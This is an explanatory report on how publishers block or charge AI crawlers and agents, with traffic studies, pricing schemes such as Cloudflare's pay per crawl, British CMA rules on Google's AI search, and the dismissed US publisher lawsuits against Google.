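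Lee and Becker argue that combined crawlers also give established search engines an unfair advantage. Sites admit Google's crawler because they need readers, so Google gets text that a new AI company must request separately and may not receive. This gives new companies a reason to hide what their crawlers are doing. Cloudflare says the largest search engine can reach about twice as much information as the leading AI companies, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*.

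Cloudflare's September compromise doesn't remove that advantage, since it lets in the combined crawlers of three very large companies. Google has been preparing the opt-out from AI search that Britain's competition regulator ordered, according to Digiday's *No playbook, just pressure*. The opt-out would help publishers if they can use it without losing ordinary search traffic.

### Signed identities and rate limits

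A crawler sends its name with every request, but any program can send any name. Some operators publish the network addresses their crawlers use, so a site can check where a request came from. A digital signature is stronger evidence of a crawler's identity. The operator publishes one key and keeps another secret. Its crawler signs each request with the secret key, and the site checks the signature with the published key. A program without the secret key can't produce a valid signature.

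Signing requests works well for admitting a particular crawler, but it does much less to keep others out. A valid signature proves that a visitor is a certain company's machine, but people don't sign their requests, so a missing signature doesn't show whether a visitor is a person or a machine. A site that refused every unsigned visitor would also refuse its human readers. Signing therefore depends on operators choosing to identify their agents, even though many sites refuse agents that identify themselves.

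Cloudflare is trying to change that incentive. It calls a bot "Verified" if the operator represents it honestly and doesn't abuse the resulting access, and it can withdraw the status. Lee and Becker also propose that requests passing through intermediaries carry the name of the company behind them. They concede that this kind of trust may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable". Hobbyists who run their own programs and people who want to browse anonymously have no company to vouch for them.

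Rate limits cap how many pages one visitor can request in a given time, so a site doesn't need to identify the visitor. They protect sites from crawlers that request so much that hosting bills rise or pages stop loading. The hosting company Kinsta found that AI bots requested cart pages on WordPress sites 3.75 million times in a single day, according to PPC Land. A limit of 60 pages a minute, for example, would slow a crawler copying a whole site from one address, but would affect few human readers.

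Limits on how many pages a visitor can request don't stop a program that requests only one, which is all a chatbot needs to answer a question. They can also restrict people who share a network address, such as students at a university or customers of a mobile network, because the site may count them as one very busy visitor.

### Logins, paywalls and AI browsers

A login keeps out programs that don't have an account. It also keeps out search engines that the site doesn't exempt and readers who don't think one article is worth registering for. Forbes's wall for ad-blocker users only required them to allow advertisements, and it still cut page views per visit by 19.3%. A login also reduces readers' privacy, since the site can connect everything they read to one account.

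Paywalls burden human readers more than other ways of blocking machines do. Even a small charge drives many people away, so a site funded by advertising could lose most of its human audience too.

Even a paywall doesn't keep out every machine, because a logged-in subscriber can ask an AI browser to summarise an article. In tests in October 2025, the CJR researchers also found that AI browsers could reach text meant only for subscribers when the same companies' chatbots could not. Such a browser looks to a website like a person using Chrome, so a publisher that tries to block it may also block readers.

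When Digiday asked publishers about AI browsers, one executive called them a "3 percent problem", too small to worry about when there were bigger ones. Others were more concerned about what Google would do with Chrome, which has about 70% of the browser market. The security company HUMAN measured a 7,851% rise in agent traffic in one year, according to Fortune (2026), although a rise that large must have started from a very small base. Training crawlers, which are the easiest for sites to block, still made up 67.5% of AI traffic.

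### What blocking did to news sites

Publishers that block crawlers may lose some human readers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) provides the main evidence, from a study of 30 large newspaper and media sites, including CNN, the BBC, *The New York Times* and ESPN. About 75% disallowed an OpenAI crawler in robots.txt at some point, starting in mid-2023. The share was below 60% among the 500 largest news sites and below 10% among the top retailers.

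The sites started blocking at different times, which made a comparison possible. For each week, Zhao and Berman compared traffic to sites that had begun to block with traffic to sites that had not yet done so or never did. They stopped in May 2024 so that AI Overviews wouldn't distort the results. They measured the change over the first six weeks of blocking with three sources of traffic data:

| Source | What it measures | Change in weekly visits | Margin of uncertainty |
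|---|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | Estimated visits worldwide | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | Estimated visits, with bots filtered out | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore | Browsing by a panel of American households | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The Comscore panel is the most important of the three sources because bot visits could not have inflated its figures from before the sites blocked them. Its estimate is similar to the others but too imprecise to rule out no effect. All three sources follow the same sites through the same weeks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be.

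Several checks support the result. Before the blocking began, traffic to the sites that blocked was not falling relative to the others. The researchers also assigned the blocking sites random starting dates 50 times, and none of these attempts produced as large a fall. Of the 24 sites that blocked, 19 changed nothing else in their robots.txt files at the time, and the other five made only minor changes.

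Other results make this finding less certain. The estimate stays negative over a longer period but can't be distinguished from zero after about 20 weeks. The effect is clearest among the 50 largest sites, smaller and uncertain among the next 50, and absent among those ranked 101 to 500. With a different statistical method, the estimated fall in the Comscore data was only about 2%.

The paper's estimate of the effect has also changed between versions. The first version, which PPC Land covered, estimated a 23% loss of traffic and reported that about 80% of top publishers blocked AI crawlers. The April 2026 revision cut the estimated loss to 7%, a large enough change that the figure may move again.

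Zhao and Berman think the most likely explanation is that chatbots mention a publisher less often when it blocks them, so fewer people remember to visit its site. But a fall within six weeks is hard to explain this way. A model's training data is usually months old when people start to use the model, so a rule written in August could barely have affected what most chatbot users read in September. Chatbots that searched the web could have responded faster, but they sent publishers little traffic in 2023. Some other change that coincided with blocking could have caused the fall, although the checks found no sign of one.

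Zhao and Berman acknowledge that a 7% loss would still be worth accepting if blocking improved a publisher's position in licensing talks. Some of the publishers apparently decided the loss wasn't worth it and removed their blocks in 2024.

The paper also examined how publishers changed their pages after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Compared with the 100 largest retail sites, interactive elements such as buttons and forms rose by 68.1%, and advertising technology rose by 50.1%. The parts of the page that hold articles fell by 31.2%, although that result is less certain. The researchers interpret these changes as a move towards pages that a language model can't easily copy and an effort to earn more from each remaining visit. The counts come from the pages' code, so a "share" button counts as much as an interactive map. More advertising scripts may also make the pages more annoying to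 read, giving people another reason to use an ad blocker or ask a chatbot.

Newsroom hiring did not contract, and advertised jobs for writers and editors held up better than other jobs at the same publishers. But the researchers counted job advertisements, not layoffs, and the main comparisons end too early to capture the large falls in search traffic since 2024.

### Amazon, Reddit and the courts

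Large platforms have also tried to shut agents out. Amazon sued Perplexity over the shopping assistant in its Comet browser, which can buy things on Amazon for a user. Amazon sells sponsored places in its search results, so it has reason to want people rather than software to see them. A lower court issued a preliminary injunction, an order that kept the assistant off Amazon while the case continued.

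The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted that order on August 4, 2026. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that the assistant had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer-hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The judges reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). They added that a ban would "impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

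Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The main lawsuit continues.

Rijo concludes that publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar, but the ruling does not go that far. The court was deciding whether to keep a temporary order, and its reasoning concerned hacking laws. Amazon can still try to block the assistant by technical means. The reasoning also depends on a person having sent the agent, so it offers much less protection to a crawler that collects pages for a company's own use.

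Reddit has relied on other legal arguments. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had copied posts to train its models in breach of Reddit's user agreement. That October it sued Perplexity and three data-collection companies, accusing them of getting around technical protections to take Reddit posts from Google's search results. Reddit's users own the copyright in what they write, so the company can't simply sue over the copying. It licenses the same posts to Google and OpenAI, and those contracts are worth less if other companies can take the posts for free. A victory on the user agreement could help publishers in general, because any site can write terms, but a court would first have to accept that a crawler's operator had agreed to them.

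### Who else gets shut out

Barriers against AI companies also affect people and organisations that take no advertising income from anyone, most clearly web archives. Three News Corp sites, including the *New York Post*, added rules against AI crawlers and against what Zhao and Berman call archival crawlers at about the same time. In August 2025 Reddit restricted what the Internet Archive could save in its Wayback Machine, a public record of old web pages, saying that AI companies had been taking Reddit's posts from there. An article that no archive has saved can disappear, or be changed without anyone being able to prove it.

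Researchers need these collections too. Zhao and Berman used the Internet Archive to count publishers' pages, and the HTTP Archive, which records how websites are built, to find out who was blocking. Many sites that disallow GPTBot also disallow CCBot, the crawler of Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives anyone copies of web pages. AI companies train on its collection, but academics also use it to study language and the web, and sites can't use robots.txt to block one group without blocking the other.

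New search engines face a similar difficulty. By default, Cloudflare blocks bots it hasn't verified, so a start-up needs its approval to index a large part of the web. Cloudflare has made the approval process more open, and Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, reports that it doesn't block combined crawlers whose operators disclose what they do with the pages. Google never needed such permission when it was small. A web closed to unknown crawlers could leave publishers even more dependent on Google, whose overviews they complain about.

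People with disabilities may also lose out. Rules against crawlers don't affect screen readers, which work inside the person's own browser, but puzzles that test whether a visitor is human can be hard or impossible for someone who can't see them. A person who can't easily use a mouse or keyboard may want an agent to fill in a form, and a site that blocks all agents on pages with advertisements blocks that agent too.

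Hidde, a blogger who writes about web standards, points out that browsers have always worked for their users, which is why they let people enlarge text, restyle pages or block advertisements. An agent that acts for a disabled user fits that tradition, and so does one that summarises an article for someone in a hurry. Both send the same request for the same page, so a publisher can't easily block the summarising agent without also blocking the one that helps the disabled user.

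## Charging machines to read

A publisher that can block machines from its pages can also charge for access. It has to block them first, because few AI companies will pay for pages that their crawlers can take for free.

The oldest arrangement is a flat licence, in which an AI company pays a fixed sum, agreed in advance, to use a publisher's articles for a set period. Each licence has to be negotiated, and few small sites are worth the trouble. Other arrangements charge for each page that a crawler fetches, or for each answer that draws on a page. Under a revenue share, the publisher receives part of what the answers earn, which may be very little.

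The unit of payment can matter more than the price. Suppose a crawler fetches an article once, and the AI company then uses its stored copy in 10,000 answers, each of which draws on nine sources. With some invented terms, the publisher receives:

| Form of payment | Terms | Payment for this article |
|---|---|---|
| Flat licence | A yearly sum for the whole archive | Nothing extra |
| Price per fetch | One cent a page | 1 cent |
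| Price per use | A twentieth of a cent per answer | $5 |
| Share of revenue | Half of advertising income of $40 per thousand answers, split nine ways | $22 |

If a crawler fetched a page again for each of 10,000 answers, the AI company would owe $100 at one cent per fetch. The publisher can count fetches in its own server records, but only the AI company knows how often it used a page and what the answers earned.

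### One request, step by step

Cloudflare introduced its version of the price per fetch, called pay per crawl, in July 2025. The site's owner decides whether to block, charge or admit each crawler. All the crawlers that it charges pay the same price, according to Cloudflare's *FAQs*. A request then goes like this:

1. The crawler sends a signed request for a page.
2. Cloudflare checks the signature and looks up the owner's setting. It turns away an unsigned request with error 400 and a blocked crawler with error 403, as Cloudflare's *Error codes* sets out.
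3. If the owner charges this crawler, Cloudflare holds the page back and returns code 402, "Payment Required", with a price such as `crawler-price: USD 0.01`.
4. The crawler's software decides whether the page is worth a cent. If not, it leaves and owes nothing. If so, it repeats the request with the line `crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01`, which commits the company to paying.
5. Cloudflare delivers the page with code 200 and the line `crawler-charged: USD 0.01`, and adds the cent to the company's bill.

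A crawler can avoid the second request by stating a maximum price in the first. If that maximum meets or exceeds the owner's price, Cloudflare charges the owner's price. Otherwise, it refuses the request. Cloudflare doesn't charge for pages that fail to load.

The web's standards reserved code 402 for payments in the 1990s, but hardly anyone used it. Card fees make one-cent payments unworkable, so Cloudflare charges the crawler's account and settles many thousands of tiny charges together.

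### What a fetch would have to cost

The example page earns $20 per thousand human views, or two cents a view. To be no worse off, its publisher needs

price per fetch = 2 cents × (human views lost per fetch − human views gained per fetch)

| Effect of the fetches on human views | Price needed per fetch |
|---|---|
| One view gained for every ten fetches | None: each free fetch is worth 0.2 cents to the site |
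| One view lost for every ten fetches | 0.2 cents |
| One view lost for every two fetches | 1 cent |
| One view lost for every fetch | 2 cents |
| Five views lost for every fetch | 10 cents |

The true number is probably small for a program that fetches a page to answer a single question, because it reads many more pages than a person would have opened. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, overviews reduced visits to outside sites by about 230 per thousand searches, and the overviews that Grossman and colleagues collected listed about nine sources each. If the losses are spread evenly, a site loses one visit for every 40 times it is used as a source, so a payment of a twentieth of a cent per use would cover the loss. If a chatbot's answer replaced every visit that the search would have produced, the payment would have to be about an eighth of a cent. These are averages, and some sites lose far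 more than others.

A cent per fetch would therefore be generous, and probably more than the revenue from many answers could cover. An answer that required reading nine pages would cost nine cents, while a search brings in four cents if Google earns $40 per thousand searches. ChatGPT earns less than $3 a year per user from advertising, which would pay for at most 33 such answers. A subscriber whose agent is doing valuable work could support a higher price.

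A price per fetch calculated this way is far too low if the crawler stores the page and reuses it. If each answer loses the publisher a fortieth of a visit, 10,000 answers from one stored copy lose it 250 visits, and it would have to charge $5 for the single fetch. Neither the publisher setting the price nor the crawler deciding whether to pay can know how many answers will use the copy.

The price a site would need to charge also depends on how many AI visits it gets. The small site with 100,000 visits a month earns $1,500 from search and would lose about $240 of that to overviews, at the 16% worked out earlier. If it receives one AI visit for every 50 human ones, as TollBit counted in mid-2025, it would have to charge 12 cents for each of 2,000 monthly fetches to recover the loss. AI traffic has probably grown since, and at ten times the volume the price would be 1.2 cents. But Google caused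 this loss, and few sites can risk charging its crawler. Other AI companies have no reason to cover the loss.

### Cloudflare, Amazon and Microsoft

Cloudflare has since added a price per use. Under its *Pay Per Use* (2026), in beta since September 30, AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare bills them and passes on the money. This solves the problem of the stored copy, but the payment covers the uses that AI companies report (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*), so the publisher has to trust their count. Constantin (2026), in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*, presented the scheme and Cloudflare's default block on training crawlers as two parts of one plan, in which AI companies lose free access and get a way to pay.

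Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also lets publishers charge AI crawlers. Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026) note in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* that the Amazon and Cloudflare systems let publishers set a price but don't help them choose one.

Microsoft announced its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026, with the Associated Press, Condé Nast, Vox Media and USA TODAY Co. among the first publishers. Microsoft promises to pay them for "delivered value", using reports of how often its products use their content. Mobius and colleagues point out that Microsoft did not explain in the announcement how it would calculate that value. The fifteen researchers, eight of whom work at Microsoft, propose a method in their paper.

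### Google's two pilots

Google runs two payment programmes for AI. The larger, the News AI pilot, pays news organisations for "enhanced content rights". It had more than 200 publications in June 2026, according to Erickson, Google's head of public policy, in *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*. By October 15 it had more than 400. CNN, the *Financial Times* and Axios were among those that joined, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google's AI news program* (2026). Google did not disclose the financial terms.

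The money is for new features, mostly inside Google News. Google is testing two of them, article overviews on publishers' Google News pages and audio briefings that listeners can customise (Ishii, 2026, *Google ニュース「News AI pilot program」世界400以上のメディアに拡大*). Joining the pilot doesn't earn a publisher anything each time an AI Overview replaces a visit.

Google also pays publishers under older arrangements. Erickson says the company pays more than 5,500 European publications for showing their content in Search, including in its AI features, and more than 2,800 partners in 33 countries through a product called News Showcase.

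The smaller programme, the "AI contribution pilot", does pay publishers when their content "contributes significantly" to a response in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the Gemini chatbot. Publishers join through Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. According to the rules quoted in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026), content counts only if it influences the answer while the model is writing it. A page that Google uses afterwards to confirm a fact, or adds as a link, doesn't qualify, so a site can appear under an answer and earn nothing from it.

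The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* gives the first real idea of the amounts, which come from people familiar with the payments:

- One early participant earns more than $1 million a year.
- Another had made $50,000 to $60,000 in a few months, a small part of its business.
- Smaller sites had made less than $1,000 over several months.
- For several small and midsize sites, the payments came to less than 0.1% of advertising revenue.

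Schwartz's headline applies the last figure to all 100 publishers, but it is wrong for the participant earning $1 million unless that company sells over $1 billion of advertising. For the small site in the example, 0.1% of $3,000 is $3 a month, compared with the $240 that overviews might cost it.

Participants see a monthly total with no explanation of how it was calculated. One of them called the programme "quite black box", according to Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*. Critics suspect that Google mainly wants legal cover. Google describes the programme as an early pilot to learn how to reward good content, and publishers can leave at any time. Google may well raise the payments later, but for now it both uses the content and decides what it was worth.

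### Setting prices by reading the articles

A publisher that sets its own price doesn't know what its pages are worth to the companies that run crawlers. Suppose a company would pay ten cents for one article and two cents for another. If both must have the same price, the publisher earns most by charging ten cents and selling only the first. With separate prices, it sells both and earns twelve cents. For thousands of articles, someone has to work out which ones should have the same price.

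*Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah, 2026) presents a pricing program for this, the LM Tree. It starts with a few broad groups of articles and tries different prices on each. Its only feedback is whether a buyer paid or left. A language model then compares articles that turned out to be valuable with articles that didn't and looks for a feature that separates them. A second model labels every article in the group by that feature. If splitting the group is expected to raise revenue, the program splits it and repeats the process on each part. Once the tree is complete, pricing a labelled article takes only a lookup, without a language model.

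The researchers tested the program on 8,939 articles from HardwareLuxx, a German technology site. They simulated 80,451 purchase requests, let each pricing method learn on 7,210 of the articles, and applied the learned prices to the other 1,729:

| Pricing method | Revenue on the test articles | Gain over a single price |
|---|---|---|
| One price for everything | $160 | – |
| Separate prices for reviews and news | $179 | 12% |
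| The site's own eight categories | $189 | 18% |
| LM Tree | $264 | 65% |

The program did better than the site's own categories because it separated articles that those categories group together. For instance, articles on the specifications of expensive graphics cards warranted a different price from other hardware articles.

No AI company bought anything in this test. The researchers assumed that a buyer would pay 0.4 cents for each time crawlers had already fetched an article, so an article with 50 fetches would sell for 20 cents. Doubling the 0.4 cents would roughly double every figure in the revenue column. The percentages depend less on that price, but they are still valid only if free fetches show how much buyers would pay. A crawler may return to a page often because the home page links to it or because the crawler is badly designed, and its operator might not pay at all if asked.

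The simulated buyers also could not switch to another source, whereas a real crawler faced with a high price for a graphics card review could look for another review of the same card. The 65% figure is good evidence that a language model can find the articles that crawlers visit most, but weak evidence of what a publisher would earn.

### Paying for facts

Mobius and colleagues argue that a page is the wrong thing to price, because an AI answer draws on single facts and comments from many pages. Their system uses language models to break each news article into short statements, which they call "lego blocks". News blocks record events, such as a vote or an air strike, and commentary blocks record opinions or context about those events. The system then merges blocks that mean the same thing and produces an index of which publishers carried each statement and when.

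When an answer uses a block, the index shows whom to pay. The paper compares three rules for crediting publishers. All three are based on imagining a reader who goes through the articles one by one, and they credit each publisher with what its article adds to what the reader already knows. Economists call this contribution, averaged over every order in which the articles could be read, a Shapley value.

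Suppose an answer worth 12 cents uses two blocks. Only publisher A has the first. B and C both have the second, and B published it before C.

| Rule | How it works | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Publishers split each block's value | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Provenance | The first to publish a block takes all of its value | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Completer | An incomplete answer is worth nothing, so the money goes to whoever completes it, averaged over every reading order | 8 | 2 | 2 |

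A does best under the third rule, because nobody can complete the answer without it.

The researchers ran 1,974 search queries about the war between Iran and the United States in the summer of 2026. On average, 22.4 publishers had reported each cited news fact, and only 27.2% of cited blocks came from a single publisher, so the choice of rule mattered. Large outlets with substantial newsgathering received 41.9% of the money under the equal rule and 46.3% to 49.6% under provenance, depending on how the researchers treated publication times.

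An ordinary answer engine couldn't apply these rules because it retrieves only a handful of articles for each question. Within those articles, 86.2% of blocks seemed to come from only one publisher. The engine therefore couldn't distinguish the outlet that broke a story from one that copied it, and all three rules gave results within a percentage point of one another.

Each rule has drawbacks. The equal rule favours commentary over reporting. If 22 publishers share the payment for a fact, each gets under 5% of it, while the only publisher of an opinion gets the whole payment. The provenance rule rewards whoever broke the story, but it moves money from small organisations to a few large ones. It would also give publishers a reason to rush stories out or falsify their timestamps. The index records who published a claim but doesn't check whether it is true.

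One heavily reported war is also an extreme case. Publishers probably overlap much less in their coverage of a town council's budget, so the choice of rule would matter less there. The method only divides a sum of money, and someone, usually at the AI company, still has to set the amount.

### Agents that pay their own way

In May 2025, Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, made the most ambitious case for machine payments. He argues that tiny payments failed because readers didn't want to keep deciding whether to pay, a problem that software agents don't have. Programs already make enormous numbers of decisions about fractions of a cent in advertising auctions. Thompson adds that if AI companies instead signed contracts with a few publishers and scraped everyone else, the companies that can afford contracts would have an advantage, and too little new writing would be funded.

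Some tools for charging machines to read now exist. In July, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) introduced a Cloudflare service that lets a site charge for any page, dataset or software tool. The gateway takes payment in stablecoins through x402, an open protocol named after the HTTP 402 "Payment Required" code. Southern reports that the gateway was in closed beta at the start of October.

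Thompson's essay also mentions an obstacle that stablecoins don't remove. A publisher pays for an article before anyone reads it, and nobody can predict what it will earn. Sites funded by advertising have the same problem, but an established one can at least sell some of its space in advance. A site funded by one-cent charges from agents would have no advance income.

Competition between sellers is a bigger difficulty. Anyone may report a fact once it is public. If 22 publishers carry it, an agent needs only one of them to let it in cheaply, and the price falls towards the cost of serving the page. Hasan's finding that tolls always pay depended on agents having no good substitute. Google, a buyer of content, seems to agree. In a policy paper covered by Press Gazette, it said deals for "specialised, non-public" content were the most likely to last. That is more encouraging for the owner of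 an archive or a database than for a free recipe site.

There are also few buyers, because only a handful of companies run the large answer engines. The largest, Google, already gets most pages through its search crawler. A small site can't bargain by threatening to withhold its pages, because the answers would hardly change without them. A seller acting for many sites could make a more serious threat. Cloudflare is the obvious candidate, but it has already backed down once over Google's crawler.

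Charging also fails wherever machines can get past the barriers, because a company that pays then has a cost that less scrupulous rivals avoid. Even a perfect barrier protects only the page, because once a fact that one AI company has paid for appears in an answer, everyone else can use it for free.

AI companies may pay more readily for things that save them work. Cloudflare's chief executive says that OpenAI already pays for hints that alert its crawler when pages have changed (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). He also expects that sites may charge less to agents that explain why they are visiting. A hint about changed pages saves the crawler a wasted visit, so an AI company has little reason to pay more for it than that visit would have cost, however much the page cost to write.

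## What courts and regulators have decided

Google has less reason than other AI companies to pay for pages, because sites already admit its crawler to appear in search results. Publishers have therefore asked courts and regulators whether a dominant search engine may require sites that want to be listed to also let it use their pages in generated answers. Britain's competition regulator has ordered Google to separate search listing from use in generated answers. A federal judge in Washington has dismissed three lawsuits that raised the question, and the European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025.

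### The British requirement

A 2024 act lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designate a company with substantial and entrenched power in a digital market and set rules for its conduct, without finding that it has broken any law. The CMA designated Google for search in October 2025, and on June 3, 2026 it imposed the rules explained in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). The rules protect anyone who puts content on the web, including the owner of a hobby site.

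Google can use a page that it copied for search in several ways. It can hand the page to a model that is writing an answer, which engineers call grounding. It can also use the page to train a model, or in fine-tuning, a later round of training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. A publisher must be able to refuse all of these:

| Use of the page | What the publisher can withhold |
|---|---|
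| Grounding answers in AI Overviews, AI Mode and similar search features | A whole site, one directory of it or a single page |
| Training and fine-tuning the models behind those features | Its search content from then on; Google need not remove what a model has already learned |
| Training and grounding Google's other AI services, such as the Gemini chatbot | Its search content, through an existing control called Google-Extended |

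The CMA extended publishers' control to fine-tuning after they warned that Google could otherwise fine-tune its models on pages it could no longer use for grounding. It also insisted that publishers be able to set these controls page by page. Google had objected that this would mean constant recrawling and patchy results for users, but the CMA saw no evidence of extra crawling and noted that Google already accepts instructions about single pages for other purposes. The CMA refused a request for separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode because it thought they would make the system too complicated, so a publisher must accept or refuse both.

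Google may not lower a site's ranking, or change how it appears in ordinary results, because the site has opted out. The requirement covers only answers shown to people in the UK, but publishers anywhere can use the controls for those answers. The CMA also barred Google from responding to a UK opt-out by punishing the publisher in other countries.

Google also may not get around an opt-out by, for example, paying another company to crawl the site. It may still use open-source datasets, which the CMA exempted because they are available to everyone. Many publishers objected to this exemption. The exemption probably matters more for training than for answers about today's news, since these datasets are rarely up to date.

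### Links, data and deadlines

When Google uses a page in a generated answer, it must take reasonable steps to attribute the content clearly and accurately and give readers a clear way to reach it. The CMA's draft guidance referred to sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that such sources are inherently hard to identify, and the CMA dropped the phrase. However, Google's own payment pilot pays publishers whose content "contributes significantly" to a response.

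Google must also report to publishers how often their content appears in its AI features, how many clicks it receives there and the resulting click rate, separately from the rest of search. It must label visits that come from these features, so publishers can use their own records to see whether those visitors stay longer. That would test Google's claim that the clicks are of higher quality. Google doesn't have to separate AI Overviews from AI Mode in this data. It told the CMA that the two increasingly work as one feature.

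Most of these duties took effect on December 3, 2026, six months after the decision. Google began showing site owners their clicks from AI features around then, and it has until March 2027 to provide the page-level controls. It must report to the CMA every six months for the first year. The CMA decided not to require an independent audit at the start.

Many publishers wanted the CMA to go further and make Google run separate crawlers for search and AI. Sites could then block the AI crawler themselves instead of trusting Google to honour a setting. The CMA judged the two remedies about equally effective and chose the controls as more proportionate. It pointed out that even with two crawlers, someone would still have to check how Google used the pages it had copied for search. But a second crawler would at least have let publishers see from their server records what Google fetched for each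 purpose.

The largest omission from the CMA's controls is payment. Several respondents asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms because they doubted that publishers could afford to opt out. The CMA still expects the controls to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations. In its press release, it says it will bring forward further measures, if needed, to secure "a fair exchange of value".

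### Google's control

Google said in March 2026 that it was developing a control to let sites opt out of its AI search features, and it told the CMA that it expected to launch parts of the control in June. By October a site could exclude its content from both AI Overviews and AI Mode, and Google had expanded the control after pressure from Britain, according to Abu-Fadel. Search Engine Journal, in an article about an American lawsuit, also says publishers can now use the control, which suggests that Google hasn't limited it to Britain. A site that opts out loses any visits it was getting from links in generated answers.

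The best evidence of how many sites have used the control should come from Google's reports to the CMA, which must include data on the use of each control. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or non-confidential version of these reports.

### Two newspaper companies against Google

Amit Mehta, the judge in all three American cases, found in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Helena World Chronicle, which runs two news sites in Arkansas, and Emmerich Newspapers of Mississippi, which runs 22, were the first publishers to test whether that finding would help them. They sued on behalf of all American online news publishers. Mehta dismissed their case on March 20, 2026, for reasons that PPC Land explains in detail.

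One problem was standing, the requirement that a plaintiff suffer the kind of harm that the law exists to prevent. Google's monopoly was in search, but the publishers had lost profits and licensing fees in online news, a different market. They replied that they took part in the search market too, both as suppliers of content and as buyers of traffic. Mehta found this contradictory, because the traffic would have to be both the thing they bought and the payment they received for their articles. In his view, they bought nothing, but put their pages on the open web and hoped that people would click.

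The publishers also claimed that Google had monopolised online news, with a 66% share. They calculated this share by adding up all visits to a list of large websites and counting every visit to Google, YouTube and Gemini as news reading. Mehta called the inference "utterly fanciful" (Tobitt, 2026, *US judge dismisses Google monopoly claim brought by local publishers*). The method counted searches for Amazon's home page and views of old music videos as news reading, but left out the millions of people who use newspapers' phone apps. The publishers also said in their complaint that the online news market was relatively easy to enter, which is hard to reconcile with a monopoly.

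The claim closest to publishers' main grievance was tying, in which a seller with market power refuses to sell one product unless the customer also buys another. The publishers first said that Google tied search traffic to the supply of news content. Mehta answered that they were supplying the content, not buying it, so there was no second purchase. "Coercive or not", he wrote, this was not a tying arrangement as courts understand it. The publishers then named AI Overviews as the second product. He held that overviews are part of search, since otherwise every kind of result on the page might be a separate product. He thought Gemini might well be a separate product, but publishers don't buy Gemini either.

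The publishers had asked for the right to opt out of AI Overviews without losing search rank, and Mehta found no legal basis for ordering it. Less than three months later, the CMA imposed nearly the same requirement. The British regulator needed only to show that the rule was a proportionate response to Google's position in search, whereas the American plaintiffs had to show that their complaint amounted to a recognised antitrust violation.

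### Chegg and Penske

The other two plaintiffs were Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *Billboard*. After the March ruling, they argued that their claims differed from the newspapers' "in outcome-determinative ways", according to MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media seek oral argument on Google's motions to dismiss* (2026).

The main difference was a theory called reciprocal dealing, in which a powerful company makes another supply it with something as the price of doing business. This suits the facts better than tying. Mehta himself had written in March that the newspapers were really describing the sale of one product in return for the supply of another. Penske Media's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Amended Complaint* (2026), the company's main brief, makes the argument roughly as follows:

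1. Google and publishers had a long-standing bargain, which Google itself called a "fundamental fair exchange". Publishers let Google copy their pages for search, and Google sent them readers.
2. Google now withholds those readers unless publishers also supply content for training and for generated answers.
3. Publishers can't refuse, because almost all of Penske's search traffic comes from Google.
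4. If several search engines competed, a publisher could leave any engine that demanded its content for free and still get readers from the others.
5. AI companies without a search monopoly pay for similar content, in some cases tens of millions of dollars, while Google pays nothing. The gap shows the effect of its power.

The fifth step is the strongest economically because it gives a market price to compare with the zero that Google pays. It doesn't prove that monopoly explains the whole gap, since Google also sends publishers far more readers than the companies that do pay, and might pay less for that reason alone. Google mainly replied that it had never promised anyone traffic, so there was no agreement to abuse. It also called AI Overviews an improvement to its product.

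The hearing gave publishers some reason for optimism. Jason Kint, who heads Digital Content Next, reported that Mehta said it "all seems really unfair" and that Google had built its improvement "on the backs of the publishers". Search Engine Journal thought the case might survive.

On September 30 Mehta dismissed both suits, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*. The publishers had shown only that they expected traffic in return for free content, and Mehta wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement", as quoted by Bryant (2026), in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*. According to a Japanese trade report by 久遠 (2026), *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, the tying claim failed again because the publishers hadn't shown two separate products, and the claim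 that Google was trying to monopolise another market failed because they had defined that market too vaguely. Mehta did not examine the state-law claims.

An awkward consequence of this reasoning is that a dominant search engine that promised traffic in its contracts would be more exposed to this kind of claim than one that promised nothing, even if publishers depended equally on both. But if a court treated every habit of a search engine as a binding bargain, it would be hard to change a results page at all. According to *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026), Mehta said that he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers but that Congress or regulators might be better placed to help.

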